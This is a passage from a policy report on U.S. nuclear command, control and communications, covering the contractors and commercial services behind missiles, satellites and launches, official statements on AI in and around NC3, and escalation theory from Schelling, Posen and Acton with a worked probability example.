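The Sentinel missile, which will replace Minuteman, is a clearer example of software that supports design. The Air Force promoted Sentinel as a showcase for digital engineering, in which designers work from shared computer models. Northrop Grumman won the $13.3 billion development contract in 2020. As of January 2026, the program still lacked two of the main digital engineering tools. One is a digital twin, a virtual copy of the whole system that engineers update with real data. The other is a digital thread, which connects design, test and maintenance records. The Air Force expected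 a plan for the twin by September 2026 and one for the thread by May 2027.

An outage in the design environment would slow engineers but would not stop a launch order. Tampering is more serious, because an intruder who altered a design file unnoticed could introduce a fault into the finished missile. Sentinel had no approved cybersecurity strategy when GAO reviewed it.

The software that Sentinel's crews will use, by contrast, will be part of live nuclear operations. Programmers had written about 18 percent of it, and the amount of code that needs nuclear certification had grown beyond the program's projections. The Pentagon withdrew its approval for Sentinel's full development after the program's costs breached a legal limit in January 2024, according to GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026). Officials aimed to restore that approval in December 2026.

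The ground software for missile-warning satellites has the most direct role in live operations. The Space Force's new system, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), will process infrared data from present and future satellites and help operators control them. Raytheon received a contract worth up to $197 million in 2020 for the data-processing part, and BAE Systems received one worth about $151 million in 2025 for the part that commands the satellites. A serious fault in the data processing could delay a warning or produce a false one, so FORGE matters far more to a nuclear decision than Sentinel's design tools do.

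The Space Force designed FORGE so that other companies can add applications to it, and its developers use methods that cloud companies made popular. Neither fact shows that FORGE runs in a commercial cloud, because programmers can use the same methods on government-owned servers. GAO reports that Sentinel and several warning satellite programs use "DevSecOps", a way of releasing software in small, frequent, security-tested updates, but this does not show who owns the computers they use.

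Government-owned systems can fail too. Raytheon spent years building a new ground control system for GPS, whose satellites carry nuclear-detonation sensors. The Space Force accepted the software in July 2025, found extensive problems when testing it with the rest of GPS, and terminated the program in April 2026. Software accounted for $3.2 billion, or 41 percent, of the cost, which implies a total of about $7.7 billion. The Space Force will upgrade the old control system instead.

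### Communications satellites

Boeing won a $2.8 billion contract in July 2025 for two Evolved Strategic SATCOM (ESS) satellites, with options for two more. They will replace the Advanced Extremely High Frequency constellation. The government will own the satellites, so the Pentagon will depend on Boeing to deliver and support them but not to keep a service running.

The Space Force plans to move much of the present constellation's conventional work to a separate family of satellites. Part of that family, Protected Tactical SATCOM-Global, will rely on designs that GAO describes as primarily commercial. Five companies shared $37.5 million for initial design work in July 2025. The Space Force wants 24 of these satellites, with the first launch in 2028, and GAO's software figures imply a total cost of about $3.6 billion. If this plan holds, commercial designs will mainly serve conventional users,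 and the nuclear and conventional missions will share less equipment than they do now.

The ground and aircraft terminals remain a weak point. Boeing's original program for them fell more than a decade behind schedule, and Hays and Mineiro treat the delay as a sign that the Pentagon neglected NC3 after the Cold War. Raytheon took over, and in 2023 it won a further $625 million contract for hardened terminals to connect the B-52 and other aircraft to the satellites.

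SpaceX is building other government networks that are harder to classify as products or services. It sells a military version of its Starlink technology under the name Starshield. In 2025 Space Force officials described MILNET as a government-owned, contractor-operated network of more than 480 satellites, which SpaceX would operate under the supervision of a Space Force mission director. The government would own the satellites but rely on the company's staff and software every day.

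No public contract, budget document or audit shows a nuclear launch order travelling over a commercial satellite network, a commercial cloud or a SpaceX-built network. Such use can't be ruled out, because the routes for launch orders are secret. The Defense Department's list of NC3 links confirms some use of commercial satellites, but that traffic could be anything from routine messages to part of a leaders' conference. The equipment that the Pentagon is buying specifically to carry launch orders, on the E-130J and ESS, belongs to the government. This is consistent with Hays and Mineiro's judgment that a mixture of commercial, allied and government satellites suits most missions but is "not necessarily optimal for NC3".

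### Warning and tracking satellites

In 2017 General Hyten, as head of STRATCOM, called the current infrared warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets" and promised to stop supporting the purchase of such satellites. The Space Force is nevertheless buying two more large satellites from Lockheed Martin for the same high orbit, under its Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared program. GAO's figures imply a total cost of about $6 billion. The main sensor's maker has overrun its costs by about $340 million, which it attributes to complex software and engineering problems. Northrop Grumman is building two companion satellites for polar orbits under contract phases worth $4.1 billion, with launches due in 2028 and 2030.

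Smaller satellites will follow in lower orbits. Boeing's subsidiary Millennium Space Systems is building 12 for medium orbit, at a total program cost of about $2.8 billion. The first six should launch in May 2027. In low orbit, the Space Development Agency is buying its Tracking Layer in successive batches from Lockheed Martin, L3Harris, Northrop Grumman, Rocket Lab and Sierra Space. The first batch will cost about $2.8 billion. In December 2025 the agency awarded agreements worth about $3.5 billion for 72 satellites in the third batch.

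The agency says it follows a "commercial development business model", with fixed prices and quick successive purchases. But it owns the satellites and companies build them to its requirements, so "commercial" refers to how it buys them. The model has not yet delivered the promised speed. The agency expected to start launching the first batch no earlier than May 2026, 13 months late, and to demonstrate it in operation in January 2027. It will have ordered the third batch more than a year before that demonstration, too soon to learn much from using the first.

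Having several suppliers does not guarantee independence, because a shortage of one specialized component can delay satellites from competing companies. Shortages of the laser terminals that link satellites helped delay the Tracking Layer, and the medium-orbit program also rates its laser terminals as a risk. The low-orbit satellites, which the agency has no public plans to harden against nuclear attack, are also not a full substitute for the large ones in a nuclear war.

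### Launch services

All these satellites reach orbit on commercial launches. The Space Force pays companies for each launch and does not own the rocket or its software. In April 2025 it awarded SpaceX, United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin contracts worth about $13.7 billion for its more demanding missions from fiscal year 2027. Only SpaceX and United Launch Alliance had rockets certified for national security launches when GAO reviewed the program. United Launch Alliance's new Vulcan rocket flew its first mission under the previous round of contracts in August 2025, after nearly three years of delays.

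This dependence has already delayed a nuclear warning satellite. Lockheed Martin completed the first of the large infrared satellites in January 2026, but a crowded launch schedule pushed its launch back seven months, to October 2026 at the earliest. The existing satellites continued to provide warning, so the delay left no known gap. A similar delay would matter more if the Space Force had to replace satellites quickly during a war, when launch sites might also be under attack. The launch company has no control over a satellite once it is in orbit.

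### Golden Dome

Golden Dome is the Trump administration's plan to defend the whole United States against missiles. In May 2025, the president put its cost at $175 billion. It is included here because missile defense and nuclear warning share sensors, so a sensor bought for Golden Dome could supply data for a nuclear decision. The Congressional Research Service notes that parts of NC3, such as the warning and tracking radars, overlap with missile defense systems, and the Space Development Agency describes its Tracking Layer as serving warning, tracking and defense.

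Companies may also have a larger operating role in missile warning. Reuters reported in April 2025 that SpaceX had proposed a "subscription service", in which the government would pay for access to tracking satellites instead of owning them. Elon Musk denied the report. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX was due to receive $2 billion for satellites to track moving targets. Neither report shows that the Pentagon has bought warning data by subscription, but such a purchase would put a commercial service at the start of the chain that leads to a presidential decision.

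Golden Dome also needs software to combine data from many sensors and match interceptors to targets. The Missile Defense Agency already has such a system, C2BMC, supplied by a team led by Lockheed Martin. Officials want the new software to connect more sensors and weapons across the armed services. They have released few details about who will supply it or whether it will exchange data with the nuclear warning system. Some connection is likely, because some radars and satellites serve both missile defense and nuclear warning.

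### The inventory

In these records, the military depends most on a small group of defense contractors. Northrop Grumman is responsible for Sentinel, the E-130J and the polar warning satellites, and it builds part of the Tracking Layer. Technology companies with mostly civilian customers have a smaller documented role. Secrecy probably hides more of their work than of the defense contractors' work, because a cloud order or data subscription leaves less public trace than an aircraft.

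In the table's satellite rows, values marked "about" are program totals derived from GAO's software percentages, except the value for the Tracking Layer's third batch. A contract ceiling is the most the government could spend under that contract.

| Item and role | Main suppliers | Value and date | Latest known status | Form | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-4C, airborne command post | SNC, with Boeing 747-8 airframes | $13 billion, 2024 | Flight tests began August 2025 | Product | Planned |
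| VC-25B, presidential aircraft | Boeing | $3.9 billion, 2018 | Deliveries due 2028 and 2029 | Product | Planned |
| E-130J, relay to submarines | Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin | $3.5 billion, 2024 | First airframe accepted October 2026 | Product, military design | Planned |
| Trusted chips | GlobalFoundries | Up to $3.1 billion, 2023 | In production | Product | Inferred |
| Radiation-hardened chips | SkyWater, Honeywell | Up to $170 million for SkyWater, 2019 | Specialized production | Product | Inferred |
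| JWCC, general cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Up to $9 billion, 2022 | In use; successor planned | Service | Inferred |
| Sentinel design environment | Northrop Grumman; cloud host undisclosed | Part of $13.3 billion, 2020 | No digital twin by January 2026 | Unclear | Inferred |
| FORGE, warning-satellite software | Raytheon, BAE Systems | Up to $197 million, 2020; about $151 million, 2025 | In development | Product | Planned |
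| ESS, strategic communications | Boeing | $2.8 billion, 2025 | In development | Product | Planned |
| Large and polar warning satellites | Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman | About $6 billion; $4.1 billion | First launch due October 2026 or later | Product | Planned |
| Medium-orbit warning satellites | Millennium Space Systems | About $2.8 billion | First launch due May 2027 | Product | Planned |
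| Tracking Layer | Five companies | About $2.8 billion for first batch; about $3.5 billion for third, 2025 | First launch due May 2026 or later | Product | Planned |
| Commercial satellite links | Not disclosed for NC3 | Not disclosed | In use; traffic unknown | Service | Confirmed |
| MILNET, military data network | SpaceX | Not disclosed | Described by officials in 2025 | Government-owned, company-operated | Inferred |
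| Launch of warning satellites | SpaceX, United Launch Alliance, Blue Origin | About $13.7 billion, 2025 | Two companies certified | Service | Feeding |
| Golden Dome sensors and software | Many; list incomplete | $175 billion estimate, 2025 | In development | Mixed | Planned |

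## Official statements and contracts: commercial AI in and around NC3

No public contract or testimony names a commercial AI model that the military uses inside NC3. Officials have announced plans to use AI in work close to NC3, in cyber defense, planning and missile maintenance. Commercial models help the Pentagon analyze intelligence and plan conventional strikes, and some of that work probably reaches people who make nuclear decisions.

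### Kinds of automation

People use "AI" for software that works in different ways, and much of the automation in NC3 is older than the companies that now sell AI models. Rule-based automation follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance. Engineers can read the rules and work out what the software will do with a given input, although a long program can still behave unexpectedly. The warning-center software that discards the redundant copy of each sensor report probably works this way. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing early-warning systems as "semi-automated" in detecting and tracking possible launches.

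Machine learning for a single task starts from examples instead. To separate missile plumes from sunlight on clouds, developers would feed a program thousands of labeled infrared images and adjust its internal numbers until its answers matched the labels. The program would then give each new image a label and a score. The developers could measure its error rate on images they had kept out of training, but that rate would hold only if future images resembled the ones already collected.

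General-purpose language models learn from large amounts of text and can summarize reports, write code or draft a plan. Some work as agents, carrying out a series of steps, such as searching several databases and combining the results. The models have no fixed list of possible outputs, so testers can only check a sample. Commercial companies build the leading models and often host them as services, whereas a narrow image classifier may come from a defense contractor and never change after delivery.

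Mishra's remark that AI had "long been integrated into NC3" is plausible for rule-based systems and perhaps for narrow machine learning, but it can't be true of modern language models, which companies began selling only around 2020.

### What Strategic Command has said

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* traces STRATCOM's push for AI to General Cotton, who said in October 2024 that AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". Decision advantage means deciding faster than an opponent or with better information.

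Cotton was more specific in March 2025, when he promised a Senate subcommittee that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (Cotton, 2025, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*). He said the command needed data scientists who could work at several levels of classification, and he hoped that digital engineering would help "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture. This wording implies that most of the adoption had yet to happen.

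Cotton also pledged that a human would stay "in the loop" for any action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Because it includes "informing," the pledge could cover an intelligence summary as well as a launch order. He did not specify what the human would have to check.

Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, has spoken about AI in more general terms. At STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in Omaha in August 2026, he said the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems, among other things, while it modernized NC3 (Salem 2026, *STRATCOM*). Staff of the Institute for Security and Technology attended the symposium to discuss early findings from their own study of AI in NC3 (Cortino 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*).

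At an intelligence conference in Tampa the same month, Correll said the first nation to use AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. But he also said AI would not replace humans in key decisions, and that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use. He complained that programs often fail to mature and that agencies keep intelligence data to themselves.

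In June, defense analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning, conventional operations and office work. They named NC3 cybersecurity as an area where nuclear work had continued.

The two accounts are compatible. Correll was telling audiences whose support he needs what he wants, while Scharre and Depp were describing where the effort goes. Neither account shows how much classified work exists, because Correll has reason not to discuss it in public and outside analysts can see little of it.

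### Candidate uses

*Left of Launch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, places the uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise well before any launch decision. Its four priority areas are security and defense, intelligence and warning, modeling and data analysis, and logistics and maintenance. The table below divides the possible uses into narrower categories. Its grades apply to machine learning and language models, not to older rule-based software.

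| Use | What the AI would receive | What it would produce | Who would act on it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion | Satellite, radar and other sensor data | One track per object, with a confidence score | Missile-warning crews | Inferred |
| Warning assessment | Tracks, intelligence reports, records of past launches | A label such as "test" or "attack", or an alert about unusual activity | NORAD's commander; intelligence analysts | Inferred |
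| Planning | Targets, available forces, enemy defenses | Draft options and simulated results | STRATCOM planners, then the president's advisers | Planned |
| Communications routing | Condition of each link, signs of jamming, message priority | A choice of path | Network equipment or its operators | Inferred |
| Cyber defense | Network traffic and computer logs | Ranked alerts, possibly automatic blocking | Network defenders | Planned |
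| Maintenance | Drawings, parts lists, repair records | Answers, charts, forecasts of part failures | Engineers and maintenance crews | Planned |

**Sensor fusion.** U.S. Space Command now runs the warning sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that combines the sensors' data, while STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the warning system as a whole. Senators asked Correll about this split before confirming him in 2025. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he favored adding "non-traditional" sensors from outside the established warning network to make warnings more accurate. He did not mention AI in that answer, but every new type of sensor makes it harder to write fixed rules for combining the data, and machine learning handles such mixtures better.

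NORAD has tried machine learning on aircraft tracks. Its Pathfinder project, which General Glen VanHerck described to Congress in 2021 as NORAD's commander, combined data from radar systems that had worked separately. Pathfinder fits the "feeding" grade, but it isn't evidence that the military uses similar software for missile warning, where there would be much less time to check a false track.

**Warning assessment.** Tactical warning concerns missiles already in flight, while strategic warning concerns preparations that may come days or weeks earlier. Correll's example in Tampa was of strategic warning, where AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst spotted them, leaving more time to warn leaders. An analyst who receives such an alert can usually look at the original images or ask for new ones, whereas NORAD's commander may have only a minute or two to judge a missile in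 flight.

Agahi notes that AI could change how information is processed, verified and presented. A screen that shows a single high-confidence assessment can hide a disagreement between a satellite and a radar that the commander would want to know about.

**Planning.** Correll told the Tampa conference that decision-support and wargaming tools could quickly model missions for leaders. Matching weapons to targets is largely a calculation that conventional software can do. Machine learning could estimate how well a strike would work, and a language model could draft the options in plain English. Planners would review the software's output, but they would find it harder to notice a reasonable option it had left out. In a crisis, the president would see only the few options left after this process.

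**Communications routing.** AI could help route messages around jammed or damaged links. It would add little to delivering a launch order, since STRATCOM and the Pentagon already send that order over several routes at once. Conferences and large data transfers would benefit more, because the network can't send all of that traffic over every route. Routing equipment chooses a path in a fraction of a second, so a person could approve the policy it follows but not each choice. This would make Cotton's pledge difficult to apply literally.

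**Cyber defense** is the use of AI with the most official support. Cotton called for "tailored incorporation" of AI to spot attempted intrusions into NC3 networks and respond in time. STRATCOM leads the Cyber Instrumentation Pilot, a project Congress ordered to give NC3 a common approach to cybersecurity. It is meant to work with any make of hardware and with other analytic tools already in NC3, and STRATCOM is tailoring it to each site and platform. The head of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's network infrastructure, is also in charge of monitoring NC3 for intrusions. Correll told senators that NC3 cybersecurity had made "tremendous strides" in two years, partly because of dedicated funding from Congress.

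None of these officials named a supplier or a model. The grade is therefore "planned", although Scharre and Depp's account suggests that some of the work is under way. Cyber defense suits machine learning because networks generate large amounts of data on normal behavior, and a false alert usually takes up only some of an analyst's time. Automatic blocking carries more risk because software that mistook a burst of crisis traffic for an attack could cut a link just when commanders needed it.

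**Maintenance.** The Air Force keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles ready to launch, and the data needed to maintain them is spread across about 60 unconnected systems, including local hard drives. Earlier attempts to bring the data together had failed. On July 24, 2026, the service asked companies about an AI agent that could draw on all of these systems through a single interface, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026). Engineers would use it to find drawings and maintenance data and to judge when parts need replacing, and they would compile less data by hand. The notice was a request for information, which comes before any contract, and it included no role for AI in launching missiles.

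A mistake by this agent might put a missile out of service or waste a scarce part, but it would not send a false warning. The greater danger may be to secrecy. The first phase would cover only controlled unclassified information, though secret data might be added later. Unclassified details can reveal secrets when combined, as STRATCOM argued when it redacted its testing instruction, and the agent's purpose is to combine scattered information. An intruder who got into it could learn more than from any one of the 60 systems.

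The Air Force has also hired a company called Air, formerly Govini, for $31 million to map the missile fleet's suppliers and find weak points. Breaking Defense could not establish how the company's platform might work with the planned agent. Neither project is clearly part of NC3, but both could affect the missiles that NC3 controls.

### The indirect route

A model outside NC3 can affect a nuclear decision. Suppose satellites photograph a foreign missile base during a crisis. Image-recognition software marks several vehicles as mobile launchers, and an analyst confirms most of the marks but doubts two. A commercial language model then condenses the analyst's report and forty others into one page, which an officer uses to brief STRATCOM's commander, who advises the president. Even if the government owns and certifies every device that carries the warning and the order, the model has influenced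 what the commander believes. If the summary leaves out the analyst's doubts, the officer, the commander and the president won't know to ask about them.

There is public evidence that nuclear command relies on intelligence data and that the Pentagon has used AI in intelligence analysis, but no public document traces one model's output from an intelligence office to a nuclear briefing. STRATCOM relies on data that the Defense Intelligence Agency collects, according to GovCIO Media, and the Air Force counts information on possible targets and political events as part of an NC3 function. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran.

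Project Maven is the best-known possible source of such inputs. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, under Shanahan, the general who later wrote about AI and nuclear command. Google worked on it until employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, now supplies the Maven Smart System under a $480 million contract it won in May 2024. The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion a year later. The system takes in satellite images, video, radar data and other reports, marks possible targets on a shared map, and helps staff match them with weapons. Analysts and targeting officers act on the results. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours.

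Maven's early users included U.S. Northern Command, whose commander also heads NORAD and so would assess a missile warning. That shared commander brings Maven close to the "feeding" grade, but it does not show that the data is shared. "Inferred" is the safer grade because no public record places Maven in the missile-warning system.

Thunderforge is a system for military planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology companies, announced it in March 2025 with Scale AI as the main contractor and Anduril and Microsoft as partners. It takes in plans, intelligence and information on available forces, then uses language models and simulations to help staff draft courses of action and compare their possible outcomes. Its first intended users were the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, the regions where a war with Russia or China would most likely begin.

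These two commands also take part in nuclear planning. Correll told senators that he would work with both to synchronize their campaign plans and the contingency plans "that involve nuclear planning". Cotton had described a wider effort called conventional-nuclear integration, which brings conventional strikes, cyber operations and other non-nuclear means into nuclear plans. STRATCOM and seven other commands were partway through a two-year test of how to develop such options before a war, refine them in a crisis and carry them out in combat. If a regional staff used Thunderforge to draft the conventional part of a combined plan, its output could reach STRATCOM's planners even if no nuclear office had bought the tool. This link is also an inference, but it needs fewer assumptions than most because the documents describe the same commands planning together.

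Language models are also spreading through ordinary staff work. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial models, opened that December and now has nearly 2 million users, according to GovCIO Media. With so many users, some people in nuclear organizations very probably use it for drafting and research. Suppliers can change quickly, as the Pentagon's March 2026 order to remove Anthropic's models showed, so the model an office uses may change while the interface stays the same.

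Human analysts made mistakes and left out doubts before language models existed, but two analysts who reached the same conclusion separately provided some confirmation. Many offices may now use the same model, so two summaries may repeat one error. A reader who doesn't know that both came from one model could mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

Opponents can also plant false material for the models to find. A model that reads thousands of public posts and videos can pass on a fabricated warning sign as well as find a real one that people missed. In Tampa, Correll warned that governments were experimenting with deepfakes and other synthetic media to manipulate leaders' perceptions, and that the United States had to protect the information behind its operational decisions. He thought controlling information might matter as much in a future war as controlling territory, according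 to Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026).

### Strikes on missiles before launch

In *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in The New Republic in June 2026, Daniel Boguslaw argued that the debate over human control of launch decisions had overlooked "left of launch" operations, which stop an enemy's missiles before they fly. (CSIS uses the same phrase for AI work that comes well before an American launch decision.) He traced the term to a 2014 memo in which the Army and Navy chiefs discussed missile defense. It has since come to cover cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers and factories.

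He argues that AI-supported intelligence made the attacks on Iran's leaders and missile production so precise that commanders will want to use the same methods against nuclear forces. Software that predicts a launch and locates the launchers could then encourage a preemptive strike. A rule that a human must approve any use of US nuclear weapons would not prevent this, because the strike could be conventional.

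Boguslaw cites government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements. Contracting records can show that a command bought a tool, but they seldom show whether staff use it to track nuclear missiles or how well it works, and they omit classified orders. The comparison with Iran is also limited, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and many of the targets were buildings at known locations. To disarm Russia or China, the United States would have to find mobile launchers and submarines at nearly the same time, and missing a few could be catastrophic.

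Scharre and Depp's article, published three days after Boguslaw's, says the Pentagon is concentrating its AI efforts on intelligence analysis and conventional planning. A low priority for AI in nuclear operations would not rule out what Boguslaw fears, because the danger he describes could arise from AI in those other areas. His claim that AI is "now coming to the nuclear arsenal" goes beyond the public evidence. His narrower point, that AI could draw the United States into attacking nuclear forces without being part of NC3, is more persuasive.

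Errors before launch would also be harder to catch. Boguslaw observes that most Cold War near-misses involved mistaking something else for missiles already in flight. Dual phenomenology, which checks a warning against a second type of sensor, guards against that mistake, but there is no such check for launch preparations. Trucks may leave a garrison to attack, to take part in an exercise or to hide from an attack, and a second sensor would only confirm that they had moved.

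## Theory: how shared and privately run systems could affect a nuclear crisis

When trucks leave a missile garrison or a warning satellite goes silent during a war, the other government has to guess why, and it may have to act on the guess. Since the 1950s, strategists have tried to work out when such guesses could lead to a nuclear war that neither side wanted. Most of their work is older than commercial satellite networks and cloud computing, but much of it applies to them with little change. Theory can show how a nuclear war might start this way but not how likely that is, because two nuclear-armed states have never fought one.

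### The fear of being struck first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, one of the founding texts, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack can grow because each side fears the other's fear. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

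Schelling then gives a numerical example in which each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0, and being surprised at −0.5. Both therefore prefer peace even to a successful attack. Each side also has a fixed chance of attacking anyway, through irrationality or accident, and both know these chances. If the chance is 0.2 on each side, restraint has an expected value of 0.64 for each and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If one side's chance rises to 0.8, restraint is worth −0.14 to its opponent and attacking is worth 0.1. The opponent therefore attacks, and the first side, foreseeing this, attacks too.

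With these values, the tipping point is a chance of 0.5. Below it, the risk of war is no higher than the risk of irrational or accidental attack that both sides began with, and above it, war is certain. The risk jumps at the tipping point instead of building gradually, as fear does in the burglar story.

Schelling got a gradual build-up only when he changed the assumptions. In one variant, the two men act out of nervousness rather than calculation. In another, each side relies on an imperfect warning system, which may miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one. For a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its opponent then has good reason to accept weaker evidence too.

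In a footnote, Schelling shows that a state can gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compares the two states to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same reasoning, a state that blinds its enemy's warning satellites to win a conventional battle may make itself less safe.

### Escalation as a by-product

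Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied how ordinary military operations could create this kind of fear. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen 1982) covers NATO's northern flank, where Western navies hunting Soviet attack submarines could also have threatened the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. His later book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen 1992), widened the study to land, naval and air warfare in 1980s Europe. In his account, the pressure to use nuclear weapons comes from commanders doing their normal work in a conventional war, rather than from a mindless accident or a deliberate preference for using them.

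A master's thesis by Lilleaas lists Posen's three paths to this result: the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe; the military's inclination toward the offensive; and the fog of war, the gaps and errors in what commanders know. A shared satellite can contribute to all three. Officers planning a conventional campaign will want to destroy it because it helps the enemy's conventional forces. If they do, the enemy will know less about what is happening and may also feel that its nuclear forces are in danger.

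### Acton's three mechanisms

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, applied this reasoning to command systems. The problem has grown since the Cold War, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018). Attacking an opponent's command and warning systems then generally took nuclear weapons, but conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyberattacks can now threaten them. In 2018, the United States expected to depend on just six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with a handful of ground stations and aircraft as backup. Later plans would add many warning satellites in lower orbits.

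Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, uses the term "incidental attacks" for strikes that aim to weaken an enemy's conventional operations but also damage its nuclear command system. He lists four reasons the danger is rising: non-nuclear weapons are improving, nuclear command relies more on shared systems, cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the US system with fewer backups, and military doctrine in all three countries favors attacks on command systems. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war.

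**Crisis instability** arises when a state fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces. In *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) describe a conventional war in which the United States attacks Russian early-warning satellites because they could help Russia defend against American non-nuclear missiles. Russia might then begin the launch sequence for its intercontinental missiles, so that it could fire them at very short notice if its radars detected an attack or were destroyed. Acton, Li and Zhao thought the United States was unlikely to fear that Russia or China could disarm it, but that this might change if its links to its nuclear forces became vulnerable.

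**Misinterpreted warning** means mistaking a conventional operation for preparation for a nuclear one. For example, Russia might destroy American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past missile defenses in Europe. Acton says in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that from Washington, "it looks like Russia is preparing for nuclear war."

**The damage-limitation window** is the period in which the United States believes it could still destroy some of an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch and intercept others in flight. The United States needs working satellites and communications systems to find mobile launchers. If China began to destroy those systems in a conventional war, American leaders might decide to attack while they still could, even if they didn't expect a Chinese nuclear strike. In a preface he added later, Acton writes that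 he doubts such an attack would work against Russia or China. He thinks leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they may not understand how ineffective it would be.

The first response in any of these cases would probably not involve using nuclear weapons. The United States might bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside enemy territory or threaten nuclear retaliation. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review already contained a threat of nuclear retaliation for non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. Acton considers that threat disproportionate and easy to dismiss as bluster.

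Acton's cases are hypothetical scenarios based on published doctrine and known weapons. No country has ever destroyed another's warning satellite, so nobody knows how a government would interpret the loss.

### An illustrative example

A simplified version of Schelling's calculation shows how the number of attacks and the meaning of each one have opposing effects. Its figures are illustrative, not estimates.

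Suppose a state would lose A if it struck first, B if it were struck first, and nothing if it waited and no attack came. If it believes an attack has probability p, its expected loss from waiting is p × B, while its loss from striking is A. Striking therefore has the lower expected loss when p is greater than A/B. If A is 60, this threshold is 0.6 when B is 100, 0.4 when B is 150 and 0.3 when B is 200.

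Damage to NC3 raises B, because a state that may lose its warning of an attack or its link to its missiles has more to fear from waiting. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023) argues that much of the literature treats the ability to retaliate after a first strike as easy to secure, but that weaknesses in command and control undermine this assumption.

Now suppose the state begins a crisis believing that the chance of a nuclear attack is 0.1, and then loses a warning satellite. Imagine 1,000 such crises, of which 100 are heading for a nuclear attack and 900 will stay conventional. An enemy preparing a nuclear attack disables the satellite with probability 0.8, or in 80 of the 100 crises. What happens in the other 900 depends on what the satellite does:

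- If the satellite also supports conventional forces, the enemy has a reason to attack it in a conventional war. With a probability of 0.2, it is lost in 180 of the 900. That makes 260 losses in all, 80 of which precede a nuclear attack, so belief in an attack rises to 0.31.
- If the satellite serves only nuclear forces, the enemy has little reason to touch it in a conventional war. With a probability of 0.02, it is lost in 18 of the 900. That makes 98 losses, 80 of which precede a nuclear attack, so belief rises to 0.82.

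Sharing thus makes each loss less alarming but makes losses more common, at 0.26 per crisis against 0.098. The threshold determines which effect wins.

| Cost of being struck first (B) | Threshold | Owner of a shared satellite | Owner of a nuclear-only satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | Waits | Strikes in 98 crises, 18 of them by mistake |
| 150 | 0.4 | Waits | Strikes in 98 crises, 18 of them by mistake |
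| 200 | 0.3 | Strikes in 260 crises, 180 of them by mistake | Strikes in 98 crises, 18 of them by mistake |

A "mistake" here is a strike on an enemy that was not going to use nuclear weapons. If the threshold is between 0.31 and 0.82, sharing prevents such mistakes, because the owner of a shared satellite can believe that the enemy hit it for conventional reasons. Below 0.31, sharing leads to ten times as many mistakes. Above 0.82, neither owner strikes on this evidence alone.

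The loss can also move the threshold. If losing the satellite raises B from 150 to 200, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while belief rises from 0.1 to 0.31, so the owner of a shared satellite strikes instead of waiting. Belief only narrowly exceeds the threshold, and the result depends on what the state believed beforehand. Losing a shared satellite raises belief to only 0.17 if it started at 0.05, but to 0.5 if it started at 0.2. The same loss is therefore much more dangerous late in a bad crisis, when belief is already higher, than at the start of a mild one.

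Of Acton's mechanisms, misinterpreted warning raises the belief that an attack is coming, while crisis instability and the damage-limitation window work mostly by lowering the threshold, since they make waiting look riskier. New weapons can also change the figures. Acton expects long-range gliding missiles with conventional warheads to give early-warning satellites a larger role in conventional war, because the satellites would probably be the best existing way to detect the missiles' launch. That would raise the 0.2 in the example.

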